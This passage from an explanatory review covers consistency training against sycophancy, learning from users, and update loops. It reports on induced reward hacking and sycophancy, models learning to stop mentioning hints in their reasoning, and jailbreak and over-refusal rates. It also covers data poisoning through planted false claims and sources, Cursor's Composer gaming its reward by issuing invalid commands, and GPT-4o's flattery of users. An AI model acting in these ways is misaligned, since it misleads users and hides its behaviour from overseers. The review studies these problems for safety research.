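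Africa and Mani state this as an "if and only if", but they prove only the "if" direction. Picking can make a fault more common even when η dips for middling scores, as long as the top-scoring answers show the fault often enough. The result also applies only to the pseudo-labels, not to the model later trained on them.

The measured η was nearly flat in most cases. In one test of reward hacking, the share of reward-hacking answers stayed between 47% and 56% across the range of scores, so no rule for picking answers by score could move that share by more than nine points. Some faults changed by far more than nine points. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, drawing one answer with no selection reduced reward hacking about as much as picking from several, and sometimes more. Self-rewarding lowered it by 22.0% with one answer and left it unchanged with eight.

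They conclude that most of the effect comes from retraining on text the model wrote, whichever answers the method picks. The control supports this for reward hacking, which fell in 70% of its runs, and emergent misalignment, which fell in 80%. But diverse decoding reduced reward hacking significantly more than the control did, so retraining on the model's own text doesn't explain the whole effect.

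The control barely changed sycophancy, so Africa and Mani attribute the rise to scoring and picking answers, but their own table makes that doubtful. Self-refinement and self-rewarding, which don't choose among several answers in the main experiment, raised sycophancy more than the other pseudo-label methods. Diverse decoding, which does, lowered it slightly. Only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the control (p = 0.042), and some methods also differed from the control by sampling at random.

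Another part of their explanation is that sycophancy is a steady habit while reward hacking is brittle, so training for agreement strengthens sycophancy and breaks up reward hacking. Sycophantic answers followed a template of validation and praise, while attempts to cheat varied widely. When an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama produced pseudo-labels for the same prompts, the labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is consistent with sycophancy being a stable error, which a vote among samples can't remove. But the comparison is between two models, and the theory is about whether one model repeats its fault when the prompt changes.

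### Why ordinary models became less sycophantic

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, got the opposite result with BCT and ACT. They trained Google's Gemma and Gemini models on pairs of questions, one plain and one in which the user says they like a wrong answer. They measured how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested. On four Gemma models, BCT raised this rate by 10 to 13 percentage points and ACT by 11 to 15. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT raised it from 86.0% to 89.2%, while ACT's increase, to 86.7%, was within the margin of error.

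| | Irpan and colleagues | Africa and Mani |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ordinary Gemma and Gemini models | Models first trained to agree with users |
| What BCT copies | The model's full response to the clean prompt | The model's word probabilities on the clean prompt |
| Learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) | The best of several, judged on sycophancy and accuracy | One fixed value |
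| Sycophancy test | Multiple-choice questions with a suggested wrong answer | Sums with a wrong answer to check |
| MMLU after training | 59% to 89%, within 2.5 points of the start | 26% for BCT, 28% for ACT |

The findings don't directly conflict, because both methods train the model to behave as it does without the cue. Irpan and colleagues warn that this can make a model consistently unsafe if it already behaves badly without the cue. Africa and Mani reconcile the two results in the same way, since their models were sycophantic before consistency training.

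That explanation fits the pseudo-label methods better than it fits BCT and ACT. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt is a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It contains no answer from the user, so the model has nothing to agree with. The damage to the models' general ability may better explain why BCT and ACT failed there. Running the same BCT code on one model before and after inducing sycophancy would distinguish between the two explanations.

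BCT had side effects on ordinary models too. Irpan and colleagues also used it against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On one test, the share of jailbreaks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. They kept only training examples in which the model refused the plain harmful request, so the drop in successful jailbreaks depended on someone deciding which behaviour was good.

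Training a model against one problem can also affect others. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found that using BCT only on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy. In long conversations with a frustrated user, methods that work on internal activity made the models less stable and less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Ignoring users who are right

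A user's suggestion is sometimes correct, and a model that ignores every suggestion would pass a test that uses only wrong ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two ordinary models with four consistency methods on the same data. They tested the models by giving hints on questions the models had answered wrongly without help. Before training, the models followed hints on more than half of these questions, whether the hint named the right answer or another wrong one. Training reduced both rates by about the same amount, with the difference ranging across the four methods from 2 points in favour of right hints to 7 points against them.

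The training objective explains much of this, because a model can always satisfy it by ignoring the hint. In addition, about 80% of the hints in the training data were wrong. Even when a hint was right, the training target was the answer the model had given without it. For one of the models, that answer disagreed with the hint on 144 of 239 questions where the hint was right.

Hints placed before the answer options, as they were in training, lost most of their influence, but hints at the end of the prompt often kept theirs. ACT and a method that matches the model's attention patterns removed less than a tenth of the wrong answers caused by these end-of-prompt hints. Gupta and colleagues also corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors by resetting a few attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one place in the text to another. The trained model was therefore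 still using the mechanism that carries a hint to the answer.

This is a drawback for an assistant that should learn from its users. If a consistency-trained model wrongly gives 1928 as the year the bridge opened and a user says it was 1932, the model may be less likely to change its answer. The study gave hints without evidence, so it doesn't show that such a model would also ignore a user who quotes the city's records.

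### Models that stop mentioning the hint

BCT may also teach a model to hide a hint's influence. It trains the model to reproduce a whole response written without the hint, so it penalises mentioning the hint as well as giving the wrong answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) worried in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that a model could learn to stop mentioning a hint while still following it. People would then find it harder to identify the cause of an error by reading the model's reasoning.

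Their method, rate matching, compares only how often the model gives the suggested answer. It samples many responses with and without the hint and gives each response to the hinted prompt a reward of

r = −(p − p₀) × (T − p)

Here p is the share of responses that give the suggested answer when the hint is present, and p₀ is the share when it is absent. T is 1 if the response being scored gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the hint raises the share from 5% to 40%, a response that gives the suggested answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. If p and p₀ are equal, every reward is 0. The reward doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so the model can still mention the hint.

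Imran and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B. BCT reduced the influence of the kind of hint used in training more than rate matching did. On five other kinds, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching helped GPT OSS on average. BCT also made both models much less likely to mention a hint that had changed their answer. Rate matching didn't significantly reduce mentions for any of the five other kinds, but it did for the trained kind with GPT OSS. Rate matching worked with as few as 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000, but rate matching sampled 256 responses per question.

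Rate matching, one of the four methods that Gupta and colleagues compared, doesn't teach a model which hints to trust. The Gemma model they trained with it chose option D on 54% of questions without a hint. This made it look more resistant to hints than it was, because a model that usually answers D will rarely follow a hint towards A.

### Matching what a model says about itself to what it does

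Consistency training can also compare a model's behaviour with its own description of that behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct states that it won't respond to requests that invoke discrimination, then writes an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. Training could remove this contradiction by changing either the behaviour or the stated rule to fit the other. Self-CTRL can do either, using reinforcement learning with a reward for how well the description predicts the behaviour.

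Pres and colleagues trained a model to produce realistic flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. The model was given the true chance for only 50 coins. For another 40, it received a higher reward when the chance it stated matched its own flips. The researchers held back the last ten for testing and used R² to measure how closely the model's stated chances matched its flips. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always stating the average. On those ten coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about the same as for a model that had been given the true chance for the other 90 (0.62).

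In a second experiment, the model wrote rules about which requests it would refuse, then acted as a panel of judges to score whether its responses followed them. Revising the rules to match the model's behaviour raised another model's accuracy at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Changing the behaviour to fit the rules cut the failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5% without causing many more refusals of harmless requests.

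Making a model's stated rule and its behaviour agree, in either direction, does not show which of them is right. If a model flatters its users, changing its description of itself to admit the flattery would help anyone checking the model but leave the fault in place. Changing the behaviour helps only if the stated rule is good. That was a reasonable assumption here, because the model had stated a better rule than it followed.

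### Can induced faults stand in for natural ones?

Africa and Mani acknowledge that the faults they induced are artificial and may not represent those of deployed models. But because they induced the faults, they knew which one was present and how common it was before the consistency training. With a natural fault, they would often have had to guess at both.

However, a high rate of misbehaviour doesn't show that a model has learned the intended fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) points out that a model may produce the behaviour all the time instead of only in response to its trigger, and proposes measuring the behaviour with the trigger removed. For example, a model that has seen about 20 sums with a confirmed answer may have learned to confirm any sum. That differs from the sycophancy seen in deployed models. Pres and colleagues, in their case for a general consistency objective,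 note that this sycophancy can come from training on users' preferences and that it led OpenAI to roll back a version of GPT-4o.

The objection most weakens the encouraging result on reward hacking. A habit learned from about a thousand examples may fade under almost any further training, which would explain why the control also reduced reward hacking. Reward hacking learned over a long course of reinforcement learning might not fade so easily. The rise in reward hacking at 70 billion weights is another reason not to expect consistency training to remove it.

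Better evidence on sycophancy comes from models with no induced fault, and it mostly suggests a reduction. Irpan et al., Gupta et al. and Imran et al. all found that models became less likely to follow the kind of hint used in training. Africa and Mani's result still matters for a developer whose model already flatters its users, because pseudo-labels taken from its conversations would contain the flattery. They recommend correcting sycophancy before any consistency training and testing for harmful behaviour again afterwards. The test step in the update loop therefore has to cover more than facts, and should include both users who are wrong about when the bridge opened and users who are right.

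## What happens when a model learns from live use?

The contradictions discussed so far were between a model's own answers. In live use, a model may also disagree with a user, for example about when the bridge opened, and either may be right. A system that learns from users' claims can therefore correct its errors or learn new ones.

### Learning whatever is surprising

Some methods for continual learning, in which training carries on as new data arrives, choose what to learn by surprise, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tested this rule on a stream of claims that included false ones. They defined surprise as

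surprise = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer the claim gives, and p(token) is the probability the model gives each one. The model trained on a claim only if its surprise was above 1, which means a typical probability below about 37% per token.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each year is one token, and that a model gives 1928 a probability of 90% and 1932 a probability of 0.1% as the year the bridge opened. If a user correctly says it opened in 1932, the claim has a surprise of 6.9. If the probabilities were swapped, a false claim that it opened in 1928 would also have a surprise of 6.9. A high surprise shows that a claim conflicts with the model, but not whether the claim or the model is right.

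The experiments used three open models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. Metales and Grabenheinrich froze the original weights and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The stream contained 400 true facts about invented people, such as birthplaces and professions, which the models couldn't have learned before. In the main setting, the stream also contained 171 false claims, about 30% of the total. About half of these were about invented people, and the rest were false versions of real facts that the model had already learned. A false claim counted as learned if the model ranked it above the alternatives after training.

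When the smallest model used only surprise to choose what to learn, it learned 84% to 93% of the false claims, depending on how common they were in the stream. It learned at least 99% of the false claims about known facts and 68% to 86% of those about invented people.

Most of the damage came from training on claims without checking whether they were true. Choosing claims by surprise made it somewhat worse where the model had been right. In a control experiment, the model trained on the same number of claims chosen at random, and false claims made up about a quarter of the training material either way. The model trained on random claims accepted 88.9% of the false claims about known facts, compared with 99.5% for the model trained on claims chosen by surprise.

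### A judge and a rollback test

Metales and Grabenheinrich then added a judge that had to approve each claim before the model trained on it. With a perfect judge, the model learned 86% of the true new facts and kept 98% of the old facts tested, compared with 80% and 93% for surprise alone. With a simulated judge that made mistakes, the model learned nearly all of the false claims the judge approved and very few of those it rejected.

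Real judges mostly erred by rejecting true claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, had a trusted source for half of the invented people. It approved only about 2 of 170 false claims but rejected about 198 of 390 true ones, nearly all of them unsourced. The model in training therefore learned only 51% of the new facts.

True updates to known facts were harder still. Phi4, a 14-billion-weight judge, accepted 99% of the new facts that came with a source but only 30% of the updates that came with one, even though its instructions said that the source was correct. Such a judge is an outside check on the model in training, but some of its own knowledge is outdated. If it also learned 1928, it may reject a user's correction even when given the city's records.

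The regression test checked for damage to existing knowledge. After the model trained on each batch of claims, a program measured whether it had become worse at recalling up to 200 unrelated facts, and restored the earlier weights if the damage passed a limit. Metales and Grabenheinrich had built this as their main safety check, and the result disappointed them. With a judge that was right 70% of the time, the program rolled back about half of the batches, yet false claims still made up 14.7% of what the model trained on, compared with 15.3% without the test. The share of true new facts learned fell from 67% to 40%.

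The test failed because a false claim about one fact barely affects the model's answers about others. A rollback also discards the true claims in a batch along with the false ones. Unrelated questions can detect forgetting but not a wrong label, so an update loop needs test questions about the bridge itself. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest testing facts close to each claim, but they didn't try it.

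### What the model already believed

Another check needs no judge. It asks the original model, as it was before any of this training, for its own answer and compares the two:

gap = surprise of the claim − surprise of the model's own answer

The system holds a claim back for review if the gap is at least 6, meaning the claim's tokens are typically about 400 times less probable than those of the model's own answer. In the bridge example, the gap is 6.9 − 0.1 = 6.8, so the system would hold back the user's claim whether it was right or wrong.

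Metales and Grabenheinrich used AUC (called AUROC in earlier sections) to measure how well the gap ranks claims. Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim has a larger gap than a randomly chosen true one.

| False claims | True claims compared with them | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| About known facts | New facts | 0.78–0.83 |
| About known facts | Updates to known facts | 0.53 |
| About invented people | New facts | 0.49–0.50 |

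The share of correct decisions depends on the cut-off, so an AUC does not measure it. With the smallest model, a cut-off of 6 held back 76% of the false claims about known facts and 27% of the true new facts. If the stream had equal numbers of true and false claims, about three-quarters of those held back would be false. But if only 50 claims in 1,000 were false, the system would hold back 38 false claims and about 257 true ones, so nearly nine in ten of the claims waiting for review would be true.

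The 0.53 is the most important result for live use. The check held back 75% of the true updates, almost as many as the 77% of false claims about known facts. A user who correctly reports that the bridge's toll has gone up contradicts the model as much as one who lies about the toll.

The model's confidence in its own answer, measured without reference to the claim, separated false claims from new facts about as well as the gap did (AUC 0.80 to 0.88). The gap therefore seems to show mainly that a claim concerns something the model already knows. Metales and Grabenheinrich add that if pre-training taught the model something false, the check holds back the correction. Stable, high-confidence errors would be the hardest to correct this way.

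### Evidence from a trusted source

To recover the true updates, Metales and Grabenheinrich let the model learn a held-back claim if a trusted source stated the same thing, whatever the judge had decided. The table shows results for the smallest model after they added 100 true updates to the stream. The simulated judge was right 90% of the time, and half the claims had sources.

| Checks | True updates learned | New facts learned | False claims about known facts believed | Old facts kept | False claims per 1,000 trained on |
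|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise only | 99% | 77% | 100% | 88% | 257 |
| Judge | 90% | 81% | 18% | 93% | 44 |
| Judge and prior beliefs | 24% | 60% | 7% | 97% | 32 |
| Judge, prior beliefs and trusted source | 62% | 72% | 9% | 94% | 24 |

The third row has the best score for keeping old facts, but a model can keep old facts by not learning updates. Once sources let more updates through, the model kept 94% of the old facts, and when every claim had a source, it learned 98% of the updates and kept 91% of the old facts. Learning true updates therefore caused some forgetting, which Metales and Grabenheinrich compare to a known side effect of editing facts in a model, where changing one fact disturbs related ones.

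The pattern was similar when phi4 was the judge. The model learned 19% of the updates with the judge alone, 7% when the system also checked prior beliefs, and 47% when it added trusted sources. Checking prior beliefs first also cut calls to the judge by 43%, although about 180 claims per run went to a review queue, and nobody measured how much work it took to review them.

The trusted sources in these runs were always right, but someone who poisons a model that learns from use, by deliberately feeding it false claims, may also be able to plant false sources. When Metales and Grabenheinrich gave 30% of the false claims about known facts a matching false source, the full system trained on 65 false claims per 1,000, versus 41 for the judge alone. Genuine but outdated sources let in no false claims, but they lowered the share of updates learned, from 63% to 48%.

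Poisoning has already happened outside the laboratory. Metales and Grabenheinrich mention a 2016 chatbot that learned from its users and was corrupted within a day. They also cite Hilel and colleagues (2025), who showed that one user with no special access could plant lasting false facts in a model through its ordinary feedback system. If an attacker has access to the model, checking a claim against the model's prior beliefs offers no real protection, so protection depends entirely on the judge.

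No combination of these checks could settle a claim that was new, true and unsourced. Metales and Grabenheinrich propose keeping such claims in an erasable memory until enough independent sources confirm them. They borrow the idea from hadith scholarship, the study of reports about the prophet Muhammad, which has a category for reports passed down by so many separate chains of people that collusion is implausible. Ten users who read the same wrong website would count as one source. The proposal is untested. The study also doesn't show what happens when users disagree with each other, because no two claims in the stream conflicted.

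An accepted update can also create a new inconsistency. When the models answered freely, they gave newly taught facts 71% to 79% of the time if the question kept its original wording, but only 39% to 41% of the time if it was reworded. A model trained to answer "1932" might give that year to one user and 1928 to another who words the question differently.

All these results come from very small models and single-sentence facts. Models with 3 billion weights did no better than the one with 1.5 billion at separating true claims from false ones, but that range is too narrow to predict how a much larger model would behave.

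### Storing lessons outside the weights

Metales and Grabenheinrich recommend a document store over weight updates for facts that change often, need a traceable source or may have to be removed. Someone still has to decide what goes into the store, because a false entry misleads every user whose question retrieves it.

The bank agents built by Tablan and colleagues kept a store of written rules, each describing a situation and what to do in it. An agent could write to the store only after a task had ended and feedback had arrived, which kept out confident mistakes made during the conversation. If a new lesson conflicted with a rule based on a verified solution, the agent had to leave the rule alone and save the conflict as a separate note. This protects good rules from bad lessons, but it would also protect a verified rule that had become outdated, unless the separate programs that tidy the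 store caught it.

The agents still failed most tasks, despite the large relative gains described earlier. Mistral Large, an openly available model, succeeded on 6.4% of attempts without the store, 10.3% with success-or-failure feedback and 17.0% with correct solutions. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% without the store to 39.7% with correct solutions.

When Mistral Large was given correct solutions, it solved more tasks but repeated its successes less reliably. After solving a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it had learned only from whether its own attempts succeeded or failed. With only that feedback, most of what it had to retain was already within its abilities. Having the right rule in the store didn't guarantee that the model would find and apply it.

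Another model can use a store after the model that wrote it is replaced. Mistral Large succeeded on 28.9% of attempts when given the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had collected, and Claude's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with the rules Mistral had collected. A developer who fine-tunes a correction into one model would have to repeat the work for its replacement. However, a wrong rule in a shared store would reach every model that reads it.

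### A support agent that learns from disagreement

Feedback from real users is less reliable than feedback from a benchmark, as a support agent called Vigil shows. ByteDance runs Vigil for customers of its cloud computing platform, and Liu, He and Zhang (2026), who work there, describe it in *Help Without Being Asked*. Vigil joins a support chat after a human analyst has taken over, and answers questions the analyst hasn't yet reached. Its weights stay fixed, but it collects entries for a knowledge base. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it processed 131,433 support sessions, sent 136,234 answers and collected 272,325 entries.

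When a customer or analyst clicks "Accept", Vigil saves its answer. If nobody does, a language model reads the rest of the chat and compares Vigil's answer with what the analyst said later. It then does one of three things with the entry behind the answer:

- It keeps the entry if the analyst agreed or nobody raised the topic again.
- It deletes the entry if the answer was completely wrong and the entry didn't fit the question.
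- It updates the entry if the two answers differed only slightly, by adding the circumstances in which each one applies.

In July 2025, for example, a customer couldn't upload a file, and Vigil learned from the chat that encoding the file name differently would fix this. When a second customer reported the same error message, Vigil suggested the same fix, but the customer didn't accept it. The second customer was using a software version with a known bug, so the same error had two causes that needed different fixes. A majority vote would have kept only one of them. Vigil instead added the software version to the entry.

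Liu and colleagues tested the system on 300 support sessions, with a language model grading the answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6, the model used in the deployed system, answered 15.4% correctly without the learned knowledge, 40.9% with the knowledge but no review of past answers, and 59.1% with both. The large gain from adding the knowledge is unsurprising, because a general model has no other source of information about recent faults on ByteDance's servers. Reviewing past answers improved the results of all seven models tested, by between 2 and 18 percentage points.

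Vigil is close to a complete update loop. It detects a conflict, takes the label from a person and changes the entry. Labeling adds little work because analysts have to answer the customers anyway. But Vigil only detects conflicts between its answers and an analyst's, so it would miss a contradiction between two of its own answers if no analyst addressed either. It also tests a changed entry only by using it with the next customer. And it treats silence as agreement, so a wrong entry stays in place if the customer gives up.

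Liu and colleagues left out a thumbs-down button because users might reject an answer over a small factual error, a missing step or a broken link, and busy users often gave no feedback at all. An early version that relied on clicks discarded useful knowledge because nobody had formally accepted it.

### When approval misleads training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

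OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a bias with the training signal. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release.

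OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had also included work on memory and fresher data, so the rollback removed changes that may have been useful along with the harmful ones. A rollback in Metales and Grabenheinrich's experiment similarly discarded true claims.

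OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account isolates the effect of the ratings, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The case is still good evidence that a developer can't rely on users' approval both to train an update and to test it. In the bridge example, a user who believes the bridge opened in 1928 may well give that answer a thumbs-up.

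After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. It had previously used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases.

### Which deployed models update their weights from use?

A few companies have described much faster updates. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains that Cursor trains the model on whether users accept its suggestions, then releases the new version and collects fresh data, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain says most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a new model every few months.

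In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The penalties for wrong answers described earlier create the same trade-off. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users rejected fewer suggestions but accepted about the same number as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

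Cursor later used the approach on Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor released new weights as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and runs a set of tests before release to check that nothing has become significantly worse. In a comparison with live users, the updated model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

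Composer also learned to earn reward without doing the work. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such behavior is easier to catch with real users than in simulated tasks. That is plausible when users can see that the work hasn't been done, but OpenAI's experience shows that users can also reward faulty behavior.

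Cursor's signal may not work for factual questions. A programmer who accepts bad code often finds out when it fails, but someone who asks when a bridge opened usually can't tell if the date is wrong by a few years.

| System | What changes | Main signal from use | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in 2025 | Weights | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other rewards | Five major updates in about a year |
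| Cursor Tab | Weights | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | Weights | Users' responses to its work | As often as every five hours |
| Vigil | Knowledge base | Accepted answers and analysts' later answers | As support sessions are reviewed |

Evidence on other products is weaker. Datawizz (2026), which sells tools for training specialised models, announced a product that turns repeated failures and users' corrections into training data, then tests each update against live traffic. Its press release includes no results. AIgazine reports that xAI improves Grok 4.20 every week using feedback from users, but the report is second-hand and unclear about how much of the improvement comes from new weights.

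OpenClaw-RL, a research system, updates a model while people are using it. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes how a second model rates each action as good, bad or neutral from what happens next, and settles the rating by majority vote. If a user asks the same question again, the system treats this as a sign of dissatisfaction. But the user might be checking whether the answer stays the same, as a contradiction detector does.

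Most agents that appear to learn from use still rely on stored text. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* says that continual learning in current agents consists entirely of inserting text files at the right moment, and presents nightly weight updates as a vision of the future. Cursor is an exception, at least for coding. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that laboratories are discarding their most valuable data, but also gives the opposing case that weight updates may be unnecessary if a model can take in months of earlier work as text.

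None of these systems is described as running the whole update loop on contradictions in a model's own answers. Cursor updates weights from users' behaviour, and Vigil uses analysts' answers to correct a store. Companies publish only part of what they do, so another developer may already run such a loop. Users' behaviour is also a more practical starting point, because accepted suggestions and dissatisfied replies arrive during normal use, while finding contradictions takes extra samples and somebody still has to look up the correct answer.
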